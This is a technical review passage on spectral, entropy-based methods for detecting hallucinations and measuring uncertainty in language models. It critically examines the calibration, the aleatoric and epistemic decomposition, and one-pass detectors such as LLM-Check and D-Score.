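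The gain over semantic entropy probably comes from answers that overlap without being equivalent. In one example from Natural Questions, Llama 2 70B answered correctly, but only two of its sampled answers counted as equivalent under the strict entailment test, so semantic entropy was high. The graded similarities gave a lower uncertainty.

The entailment model may not be necessary. Gruber and colleagues computed von Neumann entropy from the vectors of a separate text encoder and tested it on TriviaQA. It had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for Llama 4 Maverick (0.684 versus 0.673), Phi-4 (0.818 versus 0.798) and Phi-4 Mini (0.814 versus 0.789). They report that it also outperformed Kernel Language Entropy.

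### Counting meanings with the graph Laplacian

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) used the spectrum of a graph of answers before Kernel Language Entropy did. It proposed the Laplacian count, the sum of $\max(0, 1-\lambda_i)$ over the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian.

There is a simpler way to understand this count. Let each answer have a similarity of 1 to itself, and let $s_i$ be the sum of its similarities to all ten answers, including itself. If the matrix of similarities has no negative eigenvalues, then

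$$\sum_i \max(0,1-\lambda_i) = \sum_i \frac{1}{s_i}$$

Each of the six Leeds answers contributes $1/6$, each York answer $1/3$ and the Hull answer 1, which gives 3.

The Laplacian count is less sensitive to wording than the exponential of von Neumann entropy. For ten paraphrases with pairwise similarities of 0.9, the Laplacian count is 1.10 and the exponential is 1.65. But the Laplacian count is worse at separating competing answers that are similar. For two equally common answers with a similarity of 0.9, it is 1.05 and the exponential is 1.22.

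Lin and colleagues also proposed eccentricity, which uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors to represent the answers as points and measures how far they lie from their centre. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, found versions of it useful for short factual answers and for judging the quality of long ones. They were less useful for detecting when a model makes claims that a supplied document does not support, or fails to reject a question about something that does not exist.

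### From whole answers to candidate tokens

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to the choice of a single token. Suppose a model has written the first part of a price and the next token could be "699" or "499". These continuations contradict each other, whereas a choice between "an" and "the" can be equally uncertain without affecting the facts. The method therefore builds a graph of the 24 most probable next tokens, where a high weight between two tokens means that they do not contradict each other.

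An entailment model would be slow at this scale, so the method uses word statistics from Wikipedia. Two tokens that often have the same neighbours can usually replace each other in a sentence, and the method treats them as contradictory. Pairs of months averaged a non-contradiction score of 0.24 and synonyms 0.86, as intended. But pairs of animals averaged 0.83, so the method would largely miss a contradiction between two animals.

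The next step combines the heat kernel $K$ of this graph with a diagonal matrix $\Pi$ of the token probabilities:

$$M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2}K\,\Pi^{1/2}}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Pi^{1/2}K\,\Pi^{1/2})}$$

The score is the von Neumann entropy of $M$. If all the candidates contradict each other, $K$ is the identity matrix and the score is the ordinary entropy of the token probabilities. If no candidates contradict each other, $K$ is close to a multiple of the all-ones matrix, $M$ has one dominant eigenvalue, and the score is near zero.

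Unlikely candidates can distort the score because heat also flows through them. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of almost 0.5 each and contradict each other, while the other 22 are very unlikely and contradict nothing. With a heat constant of 0.3, one of the recommended values, the score is only 0.08, although the ordinary entropy is about 0.69. The two tokens appear similar because both are connected to the other 22.

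Dentan and colleagues tested the method on 9,359 claims in four languages from 16 models. Its best AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.673 for ordinary token entropy and 0.691 for Claim-Conditioned Probability, which uses an entailment model to compare candidate tokens. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.40 with the graph alone, 0.45 with the token probabilities alone and 0.48 with both, so most of the signal seems to come from the token probabilities.

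The method's main benefits are speed and precision. It added less than 6% to text generation time, while versions of Claim-Conditioned Probability with comparable accuracy added at least 46%, even on a graphics processor. It was also more often right among the highest-scoring claims, with an average precision of 0.78 compared with 0.69. The advantage in precision disappeared on a larger set with automatic labels, where the values were 0.935 and 0.937.

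### What it means to calibrate a density matrix

None of these results establish that an eigenvalue of 0.6 deserves to be called a probability of 60%. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which the forecast was 60%. Gruber and colleagues extend this idea to density matrices. Their prediction for a question $x$ is the average

$$d(x) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e(a_i)\,e(a_i)^\top$$

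where $e(a_i)$ is the unit-length embedding of the sampled answer $a_i$ from a separate encoder. This matrix has one row and column per coordinate instead of one per answer, but its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the Gram matrix divided by $m$.

The prediction is compared with the embedding $Y$ of the reference answer. A model is matrix calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[YY^\top \mid d(X)\big] = d(X)$$

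Over all questions for which the model predicts the same matrix, the average of $YY^\top$ for the reference answers should equal that matrix. For example, if a model predicts Leeds, York and Hull as the birthplace of many officials with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three embeddings are perpendicular, then 60% of these officials should have been born in Leeds, 30% in York and 10% in Hull.

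In practice, two questions rarely have the same matrix, but grouping them by their largest eigenvalue alone can make even a perfect model look overconfident. Suppose one question has the answer Leeds and another the answer Paris, with perpendicular embeddings, and the model answers both correctly every time. The largest eigenvalue is 1 for each question, but the average of $YY^\top$ over the two has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, only because the questions have different answers.

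Gruber and colleagues prove the general form of this result. If a model is matrix calibrated and $\Lambda$ is its largest predicted eigenvalue, then

$$\lambda_{\max}\big(\mathbb{E}[YY^\top\mid \Lambda]\big) \le \Lambda$$

Averaging density matrices across questions can make a model look overconfident, because the largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices cannot exceed the average of their largest eigenvalues. To reduce this effect, the researchers sort questions into eight bins by largest eigenvalue, divide each bin into five clusters with similar density matrices, and compute the eigenvalue of the reference answers separately for each cluster. The clusters still mix different subjects, so the effect may still account for some of the apparent overconfidence.

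### Temperature scaling and the link between entropy and risk

To correct overconfidence, Gruber and colleagues raise each eigenvalue to the power $1/T$ and divide by the sum:

$$\lambda_i' = \frac{\lambda_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j\lambda_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the eigenvalues more equal. This temperature is separate from the one used to sample the answers. At $T=2$, the scaled eigenvalues equal the singular values divided by their sum, which are the shares used in the effective rank. The effective rank is therefore the exponential of the von Neumann entropy of these scaled eigenvalues.

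They choose $T$ to minimise the average of $-Y^\top\ln d(X)\,Y$, which they call the risk. If the reference answer points along the $i$-th eigenvector, the penalty for that question is $-\ln\lambda_i$. In the running example, the penalty is 0.51 if the reference is Leeds, 1.20 if it is York and 2.30 if it is Hull. If these answers are correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the average penalty is 0.90, which equals the entropy. If they are correct 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, the average penalty is 1.44, so the entropy of 0.90 understates the risk.

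Average entropy equals risk for every matrix-calibrated model. This follows because, given the predicted matrix $d$, the expected penalty is $-\mathrm{Tr}(\ln d\;\mathbb{E}[YY^\top\mid d])$, and calibration lets us replace the expectation with $d$. The paper also proves that temperature scaling changes the risk only through the calibration error. The scaling can be undone, so it neither adds nor removes information about the question.

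In the experiments, average entropy and risk met at the best temperature for every model and question set. Gruber and colleagues take this as a sign that scaling produces well-calibrated eigenvalues, but the two would meet there anyway. Let $\beta=1/T$, and let $R$ and $H$ be the risk and the average entropy after scaling. If a small constant replaces any zero eigenvalues before scaling, differentiating the risk gives

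$$R(\beta)-H(\beta) = \beta\,\frac{dR}{d\beta}$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so entropy and risk are equal on the questions used to choose $T$, however poorly calibrated the model is. Calibration implies this equality, but the equality is not enough to establish calibration.

The cluster-based comparison is more informative. For Phi-4 Mini on TriviaQA, matrix scaling reduced the average gap between predicted and reference eigenvalues from 0.36 to 0.21, which is still large. Adjusting the sampling temperature instead reduced it only to 0.30.

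### Overconfidence and the film-industry example

The best temperature was above 1 for all three models (Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and Phi-4 Mini) on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which indicates overconfidence. Predictions made with a second text encoder were also overconfident in every case. However, this overconfidence is a property of the whole set-up, not just the models. The answers were sampled at temperature 0.5, so they varied less than answers sampled from the model's own probabilities would. Systematic differences in style between the sampled and reference answers could also make the predictions look overconfident.

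For Phi-4 Mini's answers about Bollywood, Hollywood and Lollywood, scaling with $T=2.51$ reduced the largest eigenvalue from 0.81 to 0.29. If the only nonzero eigenvalues had been 0.81 and 0.19, the same scaling would have reduced the larger one to 0.64, so most of the drop must come from a number of small eigenvalues, which differences in wording can produce. The value of 0.29 also doesn't estimate the share of correct answers, which was 40%. The temperature was the best one for a whole set of questions, and it also lowers the largest eigenvalue for questions that the model answers correctly.

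Better calibration does not necessarily improve the AUROC, but scaling can change how a score ranks questions because each scaled eigenvalue depends on the whole spectrum. For example, two questions may both have a largest eigenvalue of 0.6, but the first has one other eigenvalue of 0.4 and the second has eight others of 0.05 each. At $T=2$, their largest eigenvalues become 0.55 and 0.30, respectively.

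The table shows the AUROCs before and after scaling with the main encoder.

| Question set and model | Largest eigenvalue | Von Neumann entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.660 → 0.670 | 0.668 → 0.663 |
| Natural Questions, Phi-4 | 0.742 → 0.794 | 0.764 → 0.795 |
| Natural Questions, Phi-4 Mini | 0.768 → 0.778 | 0.776 → 0.774 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.690 → 0.688 | 0.684 → 0.685 |
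| TriviaQA, Phi-4 | 0.814 → 0.820 | 0.818 → 0.819 |
| TriviaQA, Phi-4 Mini | 0.808 → 0.814 | 0.814 → 0.805 |

Across both encoders, scaling improved the AUROC of the largest eigenvalue in 9 of 12 cases, but the AUROC of the entropy in only 5. The gains for the entropy were at most 0.001, except for Phi-4 on Natural Questions, while the losses reached 0.020. This may be because scaling magnifies small eigenvalues and so makes the entropy more sensitive to wording.

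### Calibrated eigenvalues are not probabilities of being correct

Calibration here means agreement with the embeddings of reference answers, which come from a separate encoder, rather than with how often the model is right. Suppose a model always answers correctly, but its wording differs from the reference answer's, so the cosine between their embeddings is 0.9. Only $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of the reference embedding's squared length then lies along the answer's direction, although the probability of being correct is 1. A wrong answer with the same cosine would also give 0.81.

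Comparing the largest eigenvalues also ignores the directions of their eigenvectors. If a model always answered Leeds to a cluster of questions whose reference answer was always York, the largest predicted and reference eigenvalues would both be 1, and the model would appear perfectly calibrated despite being wrong every time. Matrix calibration would rule this out because the two matrices differ, but the diagrams compare only the eigenvalues.

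Gruber and colleagues also compared the largest eigenvalue with the share of correct answers, using ROUGE-L to judge correctness. Scaling brought the two closer together, although it was not designed to do so. Obtaining a probability of being correct still requires fitting the score to answers labelled as right or wrong, since the reference embeddings alone do not determine that probability.

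## Whether spectra separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge

The question "What is the capital of South Africa?" has three valid answers because the branches of government sit in different cities (Azizi, 2026, *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*). Suppose a model knows all three but names only one each time, and ten samples give Pretoria six times, Cape Town three times and Bloemfontein once. When asked where an obscure official was born, the same model guesses Leeds six times, York three times and Hull once. If different cities have perpendicular unit embeddings and repeated answers have the same embedding, the two Gram matrices are identical. Every score based on the spectrum is then the same for both questions, including the von Neumann entropy (0.90) and the effective rank (2.82).

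The model should respond to the first question by asking which capital the user means, and to the second by looking up the birthplace or saying that it doesn't know. The spread is aleatoric in the first case and epistemic in the second, but the pooled answers don't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

### The variance argument

Wang and colleagues found that a score from a single response barely predicted errors. They then argue from theory that the randomness of generation hides the signs of missing knowledge within one response, so a detector needs several responses.

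Their argument starts from the law of total variance. It treats the weights $\theta$ as random, as if someone had drawn them from the many settings that fit the training data about equally well. The variance of the hidden state $h_t$ at step $t$ then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_t) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(h_t\mid\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[h_t\mid\theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

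The first part is the variance between runs of one model, averaged over models. The second is the variance between the models' average hidden states. For a one-dimensional example, suppose there are two equally likely models, and the hidden state is 1 when a model answers Leeds and −1 when it answers York.

| Behaviour of the two models | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer Leeds half the time and York half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
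| One always answers Leeds, the other always York | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Lemma 1 in the paper is a lower bound on the first part:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(h_t\mid\theta)] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert J\rVert_F^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y_t\mid h_{t-1};\theta)\big] + \Delta$$

The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the sampled token's input vector, $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries, and $\Delta$ covers higher-order effects. The bound is large if the next token is uncertain and the network magnifies differences between tokens.

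Lemma 2 is an upper bound on the second part:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[h_t\mid\theta]) \le \lVert G\rVert_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\theta) + \epsilon_t$$

Here $G$ measures how sensitive the average hidden state is to the weights, $\Sigma_\theta$ is the covariance matrix of the weights, and $\epsilon_t$ is an approximation error. If the training data constrain the weights tightly, this bound should be small. Wang and colleagues conclude that aleatoric variance may be much larger than epistemic variance. They call the analysis heuristic and describe the conclusion as a tendency that holds under certain conditions.

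The lemmas are weaker than these caveats suggest. In the proof of Lemma 1, the linear approximation gives a variance of $\mathrm{Tr}(J^\top J\,\Sigma_y)$, where $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance matrix of the token's input vector. The proof replaces this with $\lVert J\rVert_F^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y_t)$. That is correct if the vector varies equally in every direction and $\mathrm{Var}(y_t)$ is the variance in each one, but when the choice is between two plausible tokens, the vector varies in only one direction. If $\mathrm{Var}(y_t)$ means the total variance, the product is an upper bound on the trace, by an inequality that the paper uses to prove Lemma 2. The proof also doesn't establish that noise accumulates over steps, because it drops the term that would carry variance over from earlier tokens.

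The paper reports no estimates of $J$, $G$ or $\Sigma_\theta$, so the sizes of both bounds are unknown. Even tightly constrained weights can have a large total variance. For example, with 7 billion weights and a variance of one millionth each, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\theta)$ is 7,000. The aleatoric part is also not always large. The argument depends on most tokens coming from a high-entropy distribution, but in one of the paper's examples Mistral-7B gave the same wrong answer ten times, so its sampled hidden states had no variance.

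### What resampling one model measures

A deployed model has one fixed set of weights $\theta$, so the second part of the variance is zero. Ten sampled answers estimate $\mathrm{Var}(h_t\mid\theta)$, which Wang and colleagues call aleatoric. More samples make this estimate more precise but never measure the epistemic part. Measuring that part would require several models, or a technique that varies the weights, such as switching off random parts of the network. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition needs such a method, yet they recommend sampling from one model to reveal epistemic uncertainty.

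Sampling can still reveal ignorance, but the variance argument doesn't explain why. Two models that never saw the official's birthplace during training may both guess Leeds half the time and York half the time, as in the first row of the table above. Their ignorance then appears entirely in the part labelled aleatoric.

We can read spread across samples as missing knowledge only if we also assume that a model without the answer divides its probability among several answers, while a model with the answer concentrates its probability on one. Wang and colleagues state this assumption in their prose, not in their lemmas, writing that small perturbations make hidden states diverge when a model lacks knowledge, whereas a model that has the knowledge stays consistent.

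The support for the premise is empirical, in that effective rank predicts wrong answers to trivia questions well above chance. But most trivia questions have a single intended answer, so when a model's answers disagree, the most likely reason is that it doesn't know the answer. These tests are therefore little evidence about questions with several valid answers. The premise also fails when a model has learned a misconception, because it can give the same wrong answer consistently.

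Dentan and colleagues use "aleatoric" differently, to mean the inherent randomness of generation, which they consider desirable because it keeps a model creative. Their token graph is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, but it only separates differences in wording from differences in fact, and so doesn't distinguish ambiguity from lack of knowledge. In the graph, Pretoria and Cape Town are rival answers just as Leeds and York are, even though Pretoria and Cape Town are both valid capitals of South Africa.

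### Comparing answers to different clarifications

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, obtain the missing information by changing the question. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, builds on input clarification ensembling, which Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Ask a clarification model, here GPT-4o, to write up to ten clarifications of the question. For "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", one clarification might ask about teams and another about players.
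2. Sample ten answers to each clarification from the model under test, at temperature 0.5.
3. Compute an embedding of each answer with a separate text encoder.
4. Compute the von Neumann entropy of all the answers together, and the entropy of the answers to each clarification separately.

Let $\rho_i$ be the density matrix for the answers to clarification $i$, and let $\bar\rho$ be the average of these $n$ matrices, which represents the pooled answers. Then

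$$\underbrace{S(\bar\rho)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n S(\rho_i)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{S(\bar\rho)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n S(\rho_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The reasoning is that once a clarification has settled what the question means, any remaining disagreement among the answers comes from the model's lack of knowledge, while disagreement between clarifications comes from the question's ambiguity. This almost reverses the labels in the variance argument, where the spread of one model's answers counts as aleatoric.

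Because von Neumann entropy is concave, the aleatoric term cannot be negative, provided that every clarification has the same number of answers or the averages are weighted by the number of answers. Walha and colleagues prove that the same split works for any concave measure of uncertainty. The split has the same form as the law of total variance, which adds the spread within groups to the spread between them, but here the groups are clarifications instead of models.

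The table gives some examples with three clarifications and ten answers to each. Different answers are perpendicular and repeats are exact.

| Situation | Answers to the three clarifications | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows all three capitals | Pretoria ×10; Cape Town ×10; Bloemfontein ×10 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Model doesn't know the birthplace | Leeds ×6, York ×3, Hull ×1 for each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
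| Model knows only two of the capitals | Pretoria ×10; Cape Town ×10; Bloemfontein ×5, Durban ×5 | 1.33 | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| Model makes a new guess every time | 30 different answers | 3.40 | 2.30 | 1.10 |

The first three rows show the intended result. In the last row, the question is clear and the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, yet the aleatoric term is as high as it is for the capitals. The ten answers for each clarification can contain at most ten different guesses, while the pooled sample can contain 30, so the pooled entropy is higher even though all the answers come from the same distribution. More answers per clarification would reduce this error.

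The method measures the similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ as $e^{-\gamma\lVert u-v\rVert^2}$ instead of using their inner product. With $\gamma=1$, perpendicular embeddings have a similarity of 0.14, and the total for the three capitals falls only from 1.10 to 1.08. Azizi reports that Walha and colleagues used $\gamma=100$ for one dataset, AmbigInst. At that value, even two embeddings with a cosine of 0.99 have a similarity of 0.14, so small differences in wording can count almost as much as differences in meaning.

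### Detecting ambiguous questions

Walha and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric term identifies questions that human annotators had labelled ambiguous. They used 200 real search queries from AmbigQA and synthetic instructions from AmbigInst. Here the AUROC measures how well a score separates ambiguous items from clear ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones. Predictive kernel entropy is another score based on the similarities between answers' embeddings.

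| Score | AmbigQA: Phi-4 | AmbigQA: Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst: Phi-4 | AmbigInst: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.606 | 0.559 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.499 | 0.456 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| Predictive kernel entropy | 0.484 | 0.451 | 0.759 | 0.668 |
| Input clarification ensembling, aleatoric term | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| Spectral Uncertainty, aleatoric term | 0.692 | 0.604 | 0.864 | 0.860 |

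The first three scores use only pooled answers to the original question. On AmbigQA, they perform close to chance or below it, probably because a model often picks one reading of a question without mentioning the others. If it always takes the baseball question to be about teams and answers "the New York Yankees", the pooled entropy is zero, although the question is ambiguous. Clarifications bring out the alternative reading.

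On AmbigInst, predictive kernel entropy does much better than chance, so ambiguity can produce detectable spread in pooled answers. But this doesn't show that the score can distinguish ambiguity from lack of knowledge, because either could produce a high value.

Spectral Uncertainty had the highest AUROC in all four cases. It beat the next-best score by 0.10 and 0.16 on AmbigInst but by only 0.06 and 0.01 on AmbigQA. If half of the 200 AmbigQA questions are ambiguous, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the 0.01 lead means little and the 0.06 lead is uncertain.

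The results may also depend a good deal on GPT-4o, which sets the number of clarifications. If it writes only one, the aleatoric term is exactly zero whatever the model under test answers, so the score partly reflects whether GPT-4o treats a question as ambiguous. The comparison has no baseline that prompts GPT-4o directly to classify questions as ambiguous or that counts its clarifications, so we can't tell how much the sampled answers and their spectrum add.

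### Predicting wrong answers from the total

Walha and colleagues use total uncertainty, rather than either part, to predict errors. They generated one answer per question at temperature 0.1 and had GPT-4.1 compare it with the reference answer. Each question set had 300 questions. The table gives the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Question set and model | Best score from pooled answers | Input clarification ensembling | Spectral Uncertainty |
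|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Phi-4 | 0.862 | 0.895 | 0.919 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.739 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Natural Questions, Phi-4 | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.716 | 0.749 | 0.750 |

Where clarifications help, input clarification ensembling already achieves most of the gain. It groups answers by meaning and doesn't use eigenvalues. Replacing the groups with a spectrum changes the AUROC by −0.003 to 0.025.

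The comparison with pooled answers is also uneven. Both clarification methods use up to 100 answers per question, while the others use ten. A fairer baseline would sample 100 answers to the original question. GPT-4o's clarifications may also include facts that the model under test doesn't know.

### How the clarifier affects the split

The decomposition is mathematically exact for any set of clarifications, including bad ones. Suppose the clarifier only rewords the question about South Africa three times, and the model answers each version with Pretoria six times, Cape Town three times and Bloemfontein once. The method attributes all 0.90 nats to lack of knowledge, just as for the unknown birthplace. If the clarifier instead invents details about the official, such as a career in Leeds, York or Hull, and the model guesses the matching city each time, the method attributes all 1.10 nats to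 ambiguity, although the question was clear and the model didn't know the answer.

Azizi raises this objection to his own version of the method, saying that it measures variability under the chosen clarification procedure and not true ambiguity. Walha and colleagues also accept that uncertainty estimates depend on the clarifier, and they expect more capable clarifiers to improve them. They cite a finding by Hou and colleagues that fine-tuning a small model to write clarifications brings its performance close to that of larger proprietary models.

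In Azizi's main experiments, Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each wrote five clarifications per question and then answered them. The aleatoric term detected labelled ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.63, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for Walha and colleagues. Weaker clarifiers could explain the gap, but so could the different answering models, the fixed number of clarifications or the use of $\gamma=1$ throughout. Azizi didn't test an external clarifier. A direct test would keep the questions and the answering model the same and change only the clarifier.

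Three TriviaQA questions that Azizi reports for Qwen3-8B illustrate the problem. None of them is obviously ambiguous.

| Question | Sampled answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which city was Picasso born? | Malaga 100% (right) | 0.212 | 0.007 |
| Which city has the Museum of Bags and Purses? | Antwerp 72%, Madrid 28% (both wrong) | 0.270 | 0.392 |
| Who directed three named films? | Kevin Macdonald 96% (right), two others 2% each | 0.429 | 0.412 |

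For the Picasso question, almost all of the measured uncertainty is aleatoric, even though all 50 answers fell into one group. This is probably because answers tend to echo the clarification's phrasing, so answers to different clarifications differ even when they mean the same thing. The epistemic term also has a weakness, as it is slightly higher for the film question, which the model nearly always answered correctly, than for the museum question, which it always got wrong.

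### Does the epistemic term track missing knowledge?

If the split works, the epistemic term should predict missing knowledge better than the total does, especially on datasets with ambiguous questions. Azizi tested something close to this by checking whether the reference answer appeared among the 50 sampled answers. The table gives the AUROCs for predicting its absence. For the two larger Qwen models, the AUROCs are averages over four data splits and a language model rechecked apparent absences, so these results are not strictly comparable with the rest.

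| Model | AmbigQA: total | AmbigQA: epistemic | AmbigInst: total | AmbigInst: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.574 | 0.632 | – | – |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.666 | 0.665 | 0.735 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.849 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.681 | 0.756 | 0.702 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.711 | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.696 |

The epistemic term clearly helps the Qwen models on AmbigQA but makes no real difference for the other two. On AmbigInst, where Qwen3-8B had no absent answers, it does worse than the total for three of the four models. Some of these values are very noisy. For example, Gemma-4-E4B lacked the reference answer for only about 12 of the 304 instructions.

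Across 29 combinations of model and dataset, including some with purely factual questions, the average AUROC was 0.696 for the epistemic term, 0.674 for the total and 0.604 for the aleatoric term. This order is expected, but removing the aleatoric term from the total raises the AUROC by only 0.022. If the aleatoric term measured only ambiguity, it should have little to do with whether the model knows the answer, at least on factual questions, so its AUROC suggests that it also picks up some missing knowledge.

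Azizi also tried to use the split in practice. His method returns a set of candidate answers that should include the right one 90% of the time, and the set grows with both kinds of uncertainty. A fitted weight controls the influence of the epistemic term. A large weight might indicate that missing knowledge is the main problem on a dataset, so that looking up facts would help more than asking for clarification. But the weight was too unstable to support this diagnosis for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where it averaged 14.6 over four random data splits with a standard deviation of 23.8. The weight also had little effect on the output. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, varying it from 0 to 100 changed the size of the set for an average of 3.6% of test questions.

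## Spectra computed from a single answer

Sampling ten answers is slow, and the resulting score describes the question, so it doesn't tell a reader whether the particular answer they received is right. One-pass methods run a model once over the prompt and the finished answer, then analyse the hidden states. When Sriramanan and colleagues timed several detectors with Llama-2-7B, EigenScore took 98 seconds per text, including the time to sample extra answers. Their own two one-pass scores took 2.7 and 0.2 seconds, even though they covered all 32 layers.

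For a single answer, the columns of the matrix are tokens or layers, so their spread does not measure disagreement between answers. Ten answers to an easy question can have identical embeddings, but the words of one sentence have different hidden states whether or not the sentence is true. When the columns are tokens, a one-token answer gives a matrix with one column, so its effective rank is 1 whether or not the answer is correct. A one-pass score can work only if false content changes the spread that every text has.

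### Three layers at a time

Wang and colleagues also tested windows of three consecutive layers. The average effective rank was around 1.9 for nearly every response from Llama-2-7B, and the AUROC was about 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the same model with ten answers per question.

Wang and colleagues interpret the value of 1.9 as evidence that meaning changes while the model reasons, but small changes are enough to produce it. Three vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.95 have an effective rank of 1.93, mainly because effective rank is computed from the square roots of the eigenvalues. Computed from the eigenvalues themselves, it would be only 1.18. A value near 1.9 may therefore reflect routine processing, which would also explain why it varies so little.

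### LLM-Check and the log-determinant over tokens

LLM-Check, the method of Sriramanan and colleagues, uses tokens as columns. Let $H$ contain the hidden states of all $m$ tokens in the prompt and the answer at one layer, and let $\sigma_i$ be its singular values. The hidden score is

$$\frac1m\ln\det(H^\top H) = \frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m\ln\sigma_i$$

and a high value suggests a hallucination. This is the same log-volume as in EigenScore, but without the regularisation and with tokens in place of answers.

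We can also write the log-determinant as a sum over tokens, $\sum_j \ln r_j^2$, where $r_j$ is the distance from token $j$'s vector to the nearest combination of the earlier tokens' vectors. A token raises the score if its vector is long or points in a new direction. Because tokens attend only to earlier ones, the prompt's terms are the same for every answer to that prompt. With a 900-token prompt and a 100-token answer, raising every term in the answer by 0.5 raises the score, averaged over all 1,000 tokens, by only 0.05. Scores can easily differ by more than that between prompts.

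Their second measure, the attention score, uses attention maps, which are tables of how much each token attends to each of the others and to itself. No token can attend to a later one, so the map is triangular. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so each eigenvalue is the weight that a token gives to itself. The attention score is the average logarithm of these weights over tokens and attention heads (the parallel attention units in a layer).

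Sriramanan and colleagues found higher attention scores for hallucinated texts. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same quantity but suggests the opposite, that high self-attention indicates coherent reasoning and a weaker diagonal may indicate hallucination. Theory alone evidently doesn't settle whether hallucination should raise or lower the score.

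On FAVA-Annotation, a set of model-written texts with errors marked by people, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.58 for three models. The attention score had a higher AUROC, 0.68 to 0.72. The set had 167 texts with hallucinations and 167 without, so the standard error is about 0.03.

### The D-Score and conflict directions

*D-Score* replaces the log-determinant with a count. For a chosen tolerance $\tau > 1$, the score is the number of singular values that are at least $\sigma_1/\tau$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest. If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 1 and $\tau$ is 4, the cut-off is 2.5 and the D-Score is 3. Multiplying all the hidden states by the same constant does not change the score.

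The paper's rationale is that a model processing a false claim may represent the claim together with traces of doubt or counter-evidence, and that these traces add directions to the matrix. To formalise this, it writes the matrix as $S + C$, where $S$ is the coherent part and $C$ the conflict part. Suppose the singular directions of $C$ are perpendicular to those of $S$, and $\sigma_1(C) \le \sigma_1(S)$. If $q$ singular values of $C$ are at least $\sigma_1(S)/\tau$, then

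$$D_\tau(S+C) \ge D_\tau(S) + q$$

This follows because, under these assumptions, the singular values of $S+C$ are those of $S$ together with those of $C$. The largest is still $\sigma_1(S)$, so the cut-off stays the same and at least $q$ more values pass it.

The paper calls the orthogonality assumption idealised, and it is demanding because it applies to the pattern across tokens as well as to the directions in hidden-state space. Suppose ten tokens all have the vector $e_1$, and the model adds a perpendicular "doubt" vector $e_2$ to each. Every column becomes $e_1+e_2$, so the matrix still has one direction and the D-Score remains 1. If the model adds $e_2$ only to the last five tokens, a second direction appears, but the largest singular value is 2.6 times the second. Computed from the two parts separately, the ratio would be only 1.4, so the D-Score rises only if $\tau$ is larger than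 the proposition's condition implies.

The proof also holds whether or not $C$ represents conflict. A second topic or a list of unfamiliar names could add directions in the same way. Experiments are needed to test the hypothesis that false claims add more directions than true ones.

The table gives AUROCs on FAVA-Annotation and on the summarisation part of RAGTruth, where a hallucination is a statement that the supplied document does not support.

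| Score | FAVA: Llama-2-7B | FAVA: Llama-3-8B | FAVA: Vicuna-7B | RAGTruth: Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth: Llama-3-8B | RAGTruth: Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.541 | 0.550 | 0.519 |
| D-Score | 0.629 | 0.670 | 0.639 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| Attention score | 0.723 | 0.682 | 0.717 | 0.542 | – | – |

The D-Score beats the hidden score in all six cases but is still a weak detector. On FAVA, it detects only 13% to 18% of hallucinated texts at a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of clean ones.

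*D-Score* omits Sriramanan and colleagues' attention scores from its comparison, although it includes their other scores. On FAVA, the attention score does better than the D-Score for all three models, so the paper's claim that the D-Score outperforms existing methods holds only for the methods it compares.
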